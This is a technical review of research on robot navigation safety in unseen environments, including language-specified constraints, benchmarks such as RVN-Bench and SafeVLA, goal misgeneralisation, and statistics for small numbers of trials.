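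The HazardWorld benchmark includes a 13 by 13 grid with objects to collect and patches of lava, water and grass. The agent sees the 7 by 7 cells around it. Crowd workers wrote 984 rules of three kinds for the grid. Some limit how often the agent may enter a type of cell, some set how far it must stay from one, and some depend on what happened earlier, such as "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass".

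The agent, POLCO, has two parts. An interpreter reads the rule and the agent's view, and outputs a mask and a number. The mask has a 1 in every visible cell that the rule forbids, and the number is how many violations the rule allows. For a rule that allows two steps on water, the mask would mark the water cells in view, and the number would be 2. A separate policy network receives the mask and the number, along with a running count of violations, and chooses the movements.

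The interpreter trains first. An agent wanders at random, and the simulator supplies the correct mask for each view. The policy then learns to collect objects under the costs that the interpreter predicts. This order matters because the policy adapted to masks that were still wrong when both parts trained together.

Yang and colleagues tested the agents on 5,000 new maps and 197 rules whose wording did not appear in training. They also changed the task by making one object, a key, worth −3 instead of 3. The policy could practise the new task, but it received no feedback on violations, and the interpreter was not changed. POLCO exceeded the allowed number of violations less than the comparison agents did, and it earned more reward. Across the benchmark, Yang and colleagues report up to 11 times the reward and up to 1.8 times fewer violations than existing approaches.

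An agent that fed the rule and the view into a single network, and trained with the same safe learning algorithm as POLCO, broke the rules more often on the new task and in most cases learned the task less well. That supports keeping the constraint separate. POLCO could also follow several rules at once by adding their masks together, although it had trained with one rule at a time.

The maps, wordings and rewards were new, but the agent already knew lava, water and grass from training. It also saw them as cells in a grid, so it didn't have to recognise them in camera images. A second version, with a simulated robot and 2,381 rules, used distance readings. Yang and colleagues say there is still a lot of room for improvement even in these simple worlds, and name realistic visuals as a next step.

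### Adjusting priorities in unseen houses

Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023), in *Promptable Behaviors*, did use camera images and held-out houses. Their agent searches simulated houses for an object, such as a particular piece of furniture, using colour images alone. Five objectives shape its behaviour: saving time, taking a short path, exploring the house, seeing many objects, and safety, which covers collisions and places where the robot could get stuck. Its reward is a weighted sum:

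r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + w₄r₄ + w₅r₅

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. In each training run, the software draws new weights at random and gives them to the policy as an extra input. After training, a person can change the agent's priorities by changing the five weights, without retraining it. For example, they might put most of the weight on safety when a robot is searching a house where a child is asleep, or on saving time when they are in a hurry.

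The agent trained in 10,000 houses, and Hwang and colleagues tested it in 100 runs across 67 others. With equal weights on all objectives, it found the object in 60% of runs and had a safety score of 0.77. When safety counted four times as much as each other objective, the safety score rose to 0.83 and the success rate fell to 50%. When exploration got the extra weight instead, the success rate rose to 68% and the safety score fell to 0.56. Changing the weights therefore changed the agent's behaviour in houses it had never seen.

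It is harder to tell how much safer the agent became, because the safety score is a normalised total for each run and can't be converted into a collision rate. Runs with extra weight on safety were also much shorter, averaging 52 steps instead of 86, so the agent had less time to hit anything. Part of the improvement may therefore come from ending the search early. As with any fixed penalty, no weight corresponds to a particular limit on collisions.

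Most people can't express their wishes as five numerical weights, so the researchers tested several ways to infer the weights. Given a demonstration, the software finds the weights that make the person's actions most probable under the trained policy. Given comparisons, it finds the weights that best explain which of two paths people preferred. People could also compare two groups of paths, each generated from a single set of weights, which makes the difference easier to see. ChatGPT translated written instructions into weights, using a description of the task and the objectives.

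| Feedback | Amount | Similarity to experts' weights | Matching path preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 1 | 0.71 | 56% |
| Comparing single paths | 50 | 0.36 | 55% |
| Comparing groups of two | 25 | 0.94 | 65% |
| Comparing groups of five | 10 | 0.86 | 59% |
| Written instruction | 1 | 0.61 | 60% |

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the inferred weights and those that human experts chose for the same scenario, so a perfect match scores 1. The scores look better than they are, because five equal weights would score at least 0.45 against any target, and 0.63 against one that splits the weight equally between two objectives. Fifty comparisons of single paths therefore did worse than assuming equal weights, and a written instruction did at most slightly better than equal weights. The similarity reached 0.90 only after 500 comparisons of single paths.

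For the last column, people read a scenario and chose between a path generated for it and one generated for another scenario, so guessing would give 50%. Written instructions came second in this test, although a single demonstration had produced weights closer to the experts'. This result is promising for language because writing one sentence is far less work than making 25 comparisons. But 60% is still close to guessing, and people in a new house would need to notice when the robot had misunderstood them.

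The approach also limits what people can ask for. They can request more care in general, but they can't tell the robot to keep off a particular rug, because none of the five objectives concerns rugs.

### Turning a remark into a no-go area

Santos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, built a system that lets a person tell a robot what to avoid, such as the area surrounded by caution tape. A pretrained network called OWLv2, which finds objects from a written description, draws a box around the tape in the camera image. The camera also measures depth, so the software can project the box onto the floor and mark that area as forbidden on the robot's map. The system keeps every remark and looks for the objects again in each new image.

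A moving robot may already be too close to a forbidden area to turn away, so the software marks the area on the map and also calculates a safety margin V for every position and heading. Let g be the distance to the nearest forbidden area, with negative values inside it. V is the smallest g that the robot would reach if it steered as well as possible while disturbances such as wheel slip pushed it in the worst direction. If V is negative, even the best steering can't guarantee that the robot will stay out.

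While V is well above zero, an ordinary planner drives the robot. When V nears zero, a safety controller takes over and steers in the direction that raises V most. Unlike the penalties in ReQueST and HALO, this rule doesn't trade danger off against progress. Calculating V from scratch would take too long while the robot is moving, so the software starts from the previous values, since a small new obstacle leaves most of them unchanged.

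Santos and colleagues tested the system in two simulated homes, one with a workout area and one with an expensive rug, and on a real robot near caution tape. When the planner was given only the physical obstacles, the robot drove through the forbidden area each time. When the planner was also given the spoken constraint, but without the safety controller, the robot collided in one home and drove over the rug in the other, while the real robot avoided the tape but hit a physical obstacle. Only the full system satisfied both kinds of constraint in all three scenes.

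The detour lengthened the real robot's trip to its goal from 17.6 to 26.2 seconds. The safety controller controlled the robot for 29% of that run and for 62% of the run in the home with the rug. Santos and colleagues report one outcome for each method in each scene, always with the same start and goal, so the results show that the system can work but not how often it does.

Every scene was new in the sense that no part of the system had trained on demonstrations or takeovers from these places. The robot still needed a map of the physical obstacles, which it built with standard mapping software. That software cannot recognize a rug or an exercise mat as an obstacle, because their shapes barely differ from the floor's. A robot that learned only from collisions wouldn't learn to avoid them either, since driving over a rug doesn't harm the robot.

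### Recognising what the words refer to

The safety controller protects the area the detector finds, which may differ from the area the person meant. Santos and colleagues measured this by describing the workout area in several ways. With "floormat and weights", the detected area was 0.83 times the real size. With "exercise station", it was 4.04 times the real size and covered most of the room. All four descriptions of the rug gave roughly the right size, but the overlap with the true area was still fairly low, partly because the software leaves out distant parts of an object until the robot gets closer.

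An area that is too large can block the only way through, but one that is too small or missing is more dangerous because the planner then treats the hazard as free floor. If every run would take a robot across a wet patch unless it recognised the water, the detector would have to find the water in at least 98% of runs to stay within the limit of d = 0.02. Water is also hard to detect because a thin film on a shiny floor may be visible only from certain angles. Santos and colleagues mention a coffee spill among their real scenes but give no detection rate for it, and they leave calibrating the detector's output to future work.

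A remark can also come too late. In the workout scene, updating V took about 3 seconds, long enough for the simulated robot to travel about 3 metres at top speed. When the remark came 12 seconds into the run, even the full system could not keep the robot completely out of the area, though it steered the robot out as fast as it could. A person therefore has to notice the hazard early and speak before the robot gets there, which is much like the job of LaND's safety monitor. Stating a rule at the start of a run avoids the time pressure, but only for hazards that someone has thought of.

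Rules given in words are easier to correct than any kind of feedback used in training. If the robot misunderstands a rule in a new building, the person can rephrase it within seconds, for example by replacing "exercise station" with "floormat and weights". A reward model that has learned the wrong rule about colours needs new data and more training. However, rephrasing helps only if someone notices the mistake before the robot acts on it and the detector can find the object under some description.

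Demonstrations and words could also make up for each other's weaknesses. In the lobby, the detours showed that something in the middle row was off limits, but they fit "wet floor", "dark floor" and "under the lamp" equally well. One sentence from a demonstrator would identify the right one. The detours would also show the robot roughly where to look for the water, so it would be apparent if the detector missed it. Hwang and colleagues accept either demonstrations or language, but none of these experiments uses one to check the other.

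## Measuring safety in scenes the agent has never seen

Most of the experiments with human teachers don't report how often the robot failed in its training places after it was trained, so they can't show how much less safe it was in new ones. Simulated benchmarks can measure safety in both, because a computer can run the same policy through hundreds of homes and count every collision. RVN-Bench, the collection of scanned homes from the start of this report, makes this comparison for seven methods, none of which learns from human feedback.

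### A thousand runs in fifty homes

Lee and colleagues divided the homes into 800 for training, 50 for validation and 50 for testing. The agent starts at a random position and receives a goal four to eight metres away along the shortest walkable route. When it stops within 36 centimetres of the goal, it receives another and continues from there, up to 32 goals in total. A run ends early if the agent collides or takes too long. The validation and test results each cover 1,000 runs, 20 in every home.

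In the homes, where nothing moves, the simulator detects collisions using a map of the floor area that the robot's body can occupy. If a forward step would take the robot outside this area, the simulator cuts the step short and records a collision. It doesn't model physical contact, so brushing against a sofa counts the same as driving into a glass cabinet.

The benchmark reports how often the agent reaches its first goal, how many goals it reaches per run, and how many times it collides per kilometre. In the table, DD-PPO is a version of PPO that spreads its training over several processors.

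| Method | First goal, training homes | First goal, test homes | Goals per run, test | Collisions per km, training | Collisions per km, validation | Collisions per km, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViNT | 9.7% | 9.3% | 0.10 | 442.3 | 468.3 | 465.4 |
| NoMaD | 75.8% | 75.1% | 4.52 | 32.5 | 35.7 | 31.0 |
| NoMaD with collision examples | 75.0% | 76.0% | 4.61 | 31.2 | 28.6 | 25.8 |
| PPO | 82.4% | 81.9% | 8.68 | 15.6 | 16.4 | 15.5 |
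| PPO with a cost limit | 82.6% | 80.5% | 9.02 | 15.7 | 16.9 | 13.7 |
| DD-PPO | 89.9% | 88.6% | 13.90 | 9.2 | 10.5 | 8.7 |
| DD-PPO with estimated depth | 93.7% | 92.8% | 20.79 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The first three methods learned from 320,000 routes that a path planner generated. The other four learned by trial and error, and all of them did better than the first three on every measure. Lee and colleagues conclude that interacting with the environment helps substantially, which is consistent with the problem of drift in copied policies.

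### Do the policies "generalize effectively"?

Lee and colleagues claim that policies trained on RVN-Bench "generalize effectively" to unseen simulated environments. The table supports this claim if it means that performance drops little between seen and unseen homes. The best agent collided 3.5 times per kilometre in training homes and 3.6 times in test homes. Five of the seven methods collided less often in the test homes.

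The test homes were probably easier than the validation homes, because every method collided less often in them even though both sets were equally new to the agents. For DD-PPO, the two sets of unseen homes differed by 1.8 collisions per kilometre, more than either differed from the training homes. Which 50 homes are used for evaluation can therefore affect the result more than whether the agent has trained in them. It can also change which method looks safer. The agent with a cost limit did better than plain PPO in the test homes but slightly worse in the validation homes, so there is little evidence that the limit made it safer in unseen homes.

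The agents are still unsafe, even though the gap is small. At roughly six metres per goal, the best agent travelled about 125 metres in an average test run. It had 3.6 collisions per kilometre, or 0.45 per run, and since a collision ends the run, about 45% of its runs ended in one. A full run of 32 goals is roughly 190 metres long. To stay within a limit of d = 0.02 over that distance, the agent could have only about 0.1 collisions per kilometre, or 35 times fewer. Lee and colleagues say that collision-aware navigation remains unsolved.

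An average per kilometre can also hide the fact that an agent often collides in a particular home. Suppose an agent always collides after 10 metres in one home and drives 190 metres without a collision in another. One run in each gives one collision in 200 metres, or 5 per kilometre, although the agent collides on every run in the first home. Because runs end at the first collision, the agent covers most of its distance in the homes where it drives well. Results for each home would show this, but the published table contains only averages.

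### Collisions made to order

Recording collisions with a real robot is expensive, so RVN-Bench can generate them. For a normal training route, the software widens every obstacle on its map by more than the robot's radius and finds the shortest path. For a collision route, it widens the obstacles by less than the radius, so the path may pass too close to one. If the robot hits an obstacle, the software saves up to eight steps before the collision and seven from the collision onwards, with the picture frozen at the moment of contact.

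The version of NoMaD with collision examples consists of two networks. One learned from successful routes and the other from collision routes. At each step, both propose eight paths, and the software scores the paths from the first network:

score = k(d₁) / [k(d₁) + k(d₂)], where k(d) = (1 + d/α)^(−(α+1)/2)

Here d₁ is a path's average distance from the eight successful paths, d₂ is its average distance from the eight collision paths, and α is a constant. With α = 1, a path with d₁ = 0.25 and d₂ = 1 scores 0.62, and swapping the distances gives 0.38. The formula as printed picks the path with the lowest score, which would favour paths that resemble collisions, so the software presumably picks the one with the highest.

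The researchers replaced 6.25% of the normal routes with collision routes, about 20,000 in all. The collision rate fell by 20% in the validation homes and 17% in the test homes, but only 4% in the training homes. The larger benefit in new homes is encouraging for teaching robots with examples of danger. However, some of the benefit could come from choosing among eight paths at each step, which the researchers did not test separately. The agent still collided about seven times as often as the best agent.

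In their trial of NoMaD on a real robot, Lee and colleagues also compared training data. The robot reached its first goal in 6 of 20 runs after training on 54 hours of real recordings, in 12 after training on 828 hours of simulated driving, and in 15 after training on both. The collision rates were 223.5, 196.4 and 191.4 per kilometre, respectively. If a collision ended the run, as it does in the simulator, each rate comes from at most 20 collisions over about 100 metres, so these small differences mean little.

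### Showing the policy where the floor is

The homes in RVN-Bench all contain ordinary furniture. In *SAFER-Nav*, Ko, Lee and Nam (2026) tested real robots on obstacles missing from the training data. They started from ViNT, one of the pretrained models that CHOP fine-tuned with people's preferences. They kept its image encoders fixed and added a second input, a mask that marks the floor in each picture. An existing network, OneFormer, produces the masks during both training and driving, so nobody had to label new pictures.

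The masks influence the steering in two ways. They adjust the model's internal summary of the scene before it chooses its waypoints, and they feed a separate branch that predicts its own waypoints from the masks alone. To train this branch, the software takes the recorded path and, if there is an obstacle ahead, usually shifts it sideways towards the side with more free floor:

shift = 0.5 × s × c

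The factor s rises from 0.5 to 1.5 with the robot's speed, and c rises from 0.3 to 1 with the difference in free floor between the two sides. At medium speed (s = 1) and a moderate difference (c = 0.5), the path moves 0.25 units to the freer side. This formula replaces the annotator that CHOP used to teach safety.

While driving, the robot blends the two predictions and gives the branch a weight of at most 0.3. Once an obstacle leaves the camera's view, this weight falls by no more than 30% per step, so the avoidance fades gradually. This might help with the problem in HALO, where the robot turned back into obstacles it could no longer see.

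Ko and colleagues tested the system in two corridors, each about 1.7 metres wide and in a different building. They used three robots whose cameras had different fields of view. The corridors were absent from the training data, but the researchers first mapped each route, as ViNT requires. They then placed 8 plastic boxes in the shorter corridor and 13 in the longer one. In a second test, another small robot came round a corner or drove straight at one of the three. CARE, in the table, is an add-on that estimates depth and pushes the planned path away from obstacles.

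| Method | Reached the goal among boxes | Collided with the moving robot |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER-Nav | 56 of 60 | 0 of 20 |
| ViNT | 25 of 60 | 14 of 20 |
| NoMaD | 17 of 60 | 14 of 20 |
| ViNT with CARE | 17 of 60 | 5 of 20 |
| NoMaD with CARE | 10 of 60 | 4 of 20 |

Extra training alone does not explain the improvement. When Ko and colleagues removed either of the two ways the masks influence steering, the robot succeeded in only 1 or 3 of 10 runs in the shorter corridor, depending on which one they removed. The collision counts among the boxes are less informative, because they appear to cover only runs that reached the goal. With one robot in the longer corridor, ViNT averaged 0.17 collisions and SAFER-Nav 0.10, or about one collision each in total. But ViNT failed to reach the goal in four of its ten runs, and any collisions in those runs would be missing from the average.

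SAFER-Nav probably handles new obstacles because it doesn't need to identify them. It treats anything that isn't floor as an obstacle, whether a plastic box or another robot. This rule doesn't cover hazards that are part of the floor, such as a wet patch. The system also depends on OneFormer to recognise the floor in a new building, and Ko and colleagues warn that errors in the segmentation masks can make it less safe.

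### SafeVLA and a change of wallpaper

RVN-Bench counts only collisions. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures five kinds of safety violation in a simulator of furnished houses. The simulator counts one violation if the robot gets stuck or collides in a tight corner, hits something it saw earlier but can no longer see, damages fragile objects near the one it is handling, knocks down something unstable, or touches dangerous equipment. The robot receives camera images and a written instruction, such as to find a bed.

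SafeVLA starts with a policy trained by imitation and trains it further with the Lagrangian method. The cost limit was 20% of the level at which cost had settled for FLaRe, the same policy trained only to complete its tasks. In 200 houses absent from training, SafeVLA found its target in 86.5% of runs with an average cost of 1.85, while FLaRe succeeded in 82.2% with a cost of 12.36. A version with a fixed penalty for violations succeeded in 75% with a cost of 4.76.

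The variety of the training houses strongly affected the results. When Zhang and colleagues used the same method to train in simplified one-room scenes without the special hazards, the cost in testing rose to 5.01 and the success rate fell to 64.5%. Even with an accurate cost signal, a policy trained only in simple scenes was not safe in full houses.

Zhang and colleagues then changed the appearance of the test scenes, for example by recolouring walls and floors. In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) repeated some of these tests with SafeVLA and their own method. The table shows the average cost per run on the navigation task. For the tests in the last row, only Zhang and colleagues also changed the objects' materials.

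| Change | SafeVLA, tested by Zhang and colleagues | SafeVLA, tested by Tayal and Nambi | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.85 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Colours | 3.10 | 3.42 | 1.17 |
| Lighting | 2.49 | 2.33 | 0.91 |
| Materials | 2.98 | not tested | not tested |
| All together | 3.21 | 3.27 | 0.77 |

SafeVLA met its cost limit in normal scenes but exceeded it under every change that Zhang and colleagues made, including changes to wall colour. The limit was 2.32, which is 20% of FLaRe's cost of about 11.6. Zhang and colleagues call the effect of these changes limited, and the safety training was still useful, since SafeVLA's cost stayed far below what FLaRe incurred in unaltered scenes.

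ShieldVLA trains a network to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe from its current position. Training rewards only progress when it can, and only getting back to safety when it can't. A vision-language model scores each picture for danger using a written list of questions, such as how close the nearest obstacle is. ShieldVLA's safety violations fell when the scenes changed. Tayal and Nambi think the safety network's estimates are more cautious in unfamiliar scenes, which steers the robot away from danger earlier. But this explanation doesn't fit their description of the system, in which the finished policy runs without that network.

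They also count a run as successful only if the robot reaches its goal without a violation. By this standard, SafeVLA succeeded in 59% of runs in normal scenes, far below the 86.5% in its own paper, so many of the successes reported there must have included a violation.

Zhang and colleagues also tested SafeVLA in 81 types of scene, including shops and hospitals, that differed from the training houses. The average cost fell to 1.0, compared with 10.5 for FLaRe, but the success rate also fell, to 39%. In a separate test where the task was nearly impossible, SafeVLA often stopped moving after a while. If it did the same in the shops and hospitals, part of its low cost there came from doing less. Measuring cost per metre travelled would help to distinguish caution from inactivity.

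To test SafeVLA on new kinds of hazard, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 examine unsafe runs and propose five additional rules, such as not hitting walls. SafeVLA's total cost under these rules was 0.53, compared with 11.14 for FLaRe. But more than 95% of the violations under the new rules were also violations under the original five, so the test provides little evidence about hazards that the training left out.

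### A programmed teacher

These studies show that safety training can reduce violations in places an agent has never seen, but not whether human feedback can do the same, because no person told any of these agents what was dangerous. A simulator flags each violation as it happens and applies the same rule in every house, which human teachers can't do reliably.

If a policy trained with perfect programmed labels becomes less safe when the walls change colour, imperfect human labels probably wouldn't make it safer. But human feedback could improve on programmed costs where people notice hazards that a programmer forgot, as LaND's monitor did with driveways. RVN-Bench already has the separate homes needed to compare the same agent with and without human feedback.

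### Driving well towards the wrong thing

An agent can fail in a new place because it can no longer drive properly. It can also drive perfectly well while following the wrong cue. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of the second kind of failure, which they call goal misgeneralisation. An agent shows it if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average over its paths τ,

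p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

The left side is the probability of a path if an agent pursuing some goal produced it, averaged over many possible goals. The right side is the probability of the same path if a policy with no goal produced it. In other words, the agent's movements look purposeful, but they serve a different goal from the one it was trained to pursue.

In their best-known experiment, a simulated mouse learned to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse still navigated skilfully to the top right corner. It could solve new mazes because the layouts had varied throughout training, but it had never seen a maze where going to the cheese and going to the top right corner led to different places.

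In a second maze, Langosco and colleagues trained the agent to reach a yellow diagonal line. When they then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 cases. The agent could have learned from training to seek either the colour or the shape, and it mostly chose by colour. Kazantzidis and colleagues' racing car may also have relied on colour to tell grey roads from green grass.

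The same thing could happen with a safety constraint. Suppose people teach a robot by taking over when it nears stairs, in buildings where every staircase has a yellow strip along its edge. The robot may learn to stop at yellow strips. In a new building with plain grey stairs, it would avoid the furniture but drive off the top step. Testing it in more buildings with yellow strips would not reveal the problem. Similarly, the small gap in RVN-Bench can't rule out wrong cues, because the benchmark's test homes come from the same collection of scans as its training homes.

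SafeVLA's recoloured rooms are a better test, because they change the colours without moving the hazards. The policy's safety cost rose by two thirds in these rooms, while its success rate fell only from 86.5% to 80.4%. The policy may have partly learned to recognise danger by colour, or it may have judged distances less well in unfamiliar colours, and the averages can't distinguish between these explanations.

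*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined the network that Langosco and colleagues had trained and found that it pursues several goals, going to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. A few successful runs in a new building are therefore weak evidence that a robot has learned the right cue.

More varied training can help, sometimes with very little extra data. In CoinRun, the platform game in which Kenton and colleagues also tested their agents, the coin was always at the right-hand end, and agents learned to run right and ignore it. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, agents pursued it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. The maze needed more variety, and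 the mouse kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region.

The agent may also learn from the new place. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept training in levels with the coin elsewhere, without receiving any reward there, and reports that it pursued the coin correctly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilt the maze to study remedies, with an adjustable probability that an edit moves the cheese to a random position instead of the corner. Given the 2% result, it may help to collect some human feedback in places where the likely cues do not appear together, such as stairs without yellow strips.

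### What ten runs can show

Many of the real-robot results in this field come from ten runs or fewer per condition. If a robot succeeds in a share p of n runs, the Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for its true success rate:

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. HALO succeeded in 8 of 10 runs in the corridor with glass walls, so the centre is 0.72 and the margin is 0.23. Its true success rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%, which means it could fail as often as every second run or as rarely as about once in 17.

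The intervals for two methods can overlap widely even when their results look different. With one robot in the shorter corridor, SAFER-Nav reached the goal in 9 of 10 runs and ViNT in 6. The intervals are 60% to 98% and 31% to 83%, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that SAFER-Nav is better. In total, SAFER-Nav reached the goal in 56 of 60 runs and ViNT in 25 of 60, which is much stronger evidence that SAFER-Nav is better in these corridors.

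A perfect record also leaves room for failures. If a robot fails with probability q, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that a perfect record leaves open, at one-sided 95% confidence, is the q for which this chance is 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

SAFER-Nav's 20 encounters without a collision give q = 0.139. The robot could still collide in about 14% of such encounters, far above the limit of d = 0.02, because a robot with that collision rate would get through 20 encounters without a collision one time in twenty.

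Showing that a failure rate is below 2% takes 149 runs without a failure. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299, or 473 if one run fails. Doing this many runs would be demanding but possible. A run with 13 boxes in Ko and colleagues' longer corridor took about 130 seconds, so 299 runs would take about 11 hours of driving, plus the time to rearrange the boxes.

### Why one building counts once

Those 11 hours would establish a failure rate for one corridor. The formula assumes independent trials, but runs in the same building share its doors, floor and lighting. Suppose one building in ten has a kind of glass door that the robot always hits, and the robot never fails anywhere else. If researchers pick one building at random and run 299 trials in it, they have a 90% chance of seeing no failures. They might then report a failure rate below 1%, although the robot fails in 10% of buildings. One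 trial in each of 299 randomly chosen buildings would almost certainly expose the problem.

Real cases usually lie between these extremes, because failures also depend on where the robot starts and how people move. Statisticians estimate the number of independent trials that a set of repeated runs is worth with

n_effective = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number in each building, and ρ measures how similar results within one building are. ρ is 0 when those results are no more alike than results from different buildings, and 1 when they are identical. RVN-Bench has 1,000 test runs, with 20 in each home. If ρ were 0.3, these runs would give about as much information as 149 independent runs. With the same ρ, 300 runs in a single building would give about as much as three.

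The static tests of SAFER-Nav and its four competitors total 300 runs, but in only two corridors. That is reasonable for comparing the methods, because all five were tested in the same corridors. It is much less useful for estimating how often SAFER-Nav would fail in a third building. APPLI's simulated test is much better for that purpose because it covered 300 separate environments, although its robot had a laser scanner instead of a camera.

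Even separate buildings are independent samples only of the collection they come from. SafeVLA's 200 test houses came from the same generator as its training houses. If that generator never produces a glass door or an unmarked step, testing on another thousand of its houses would make the safety estimate more precise but would not show how the agent handles those hazards.
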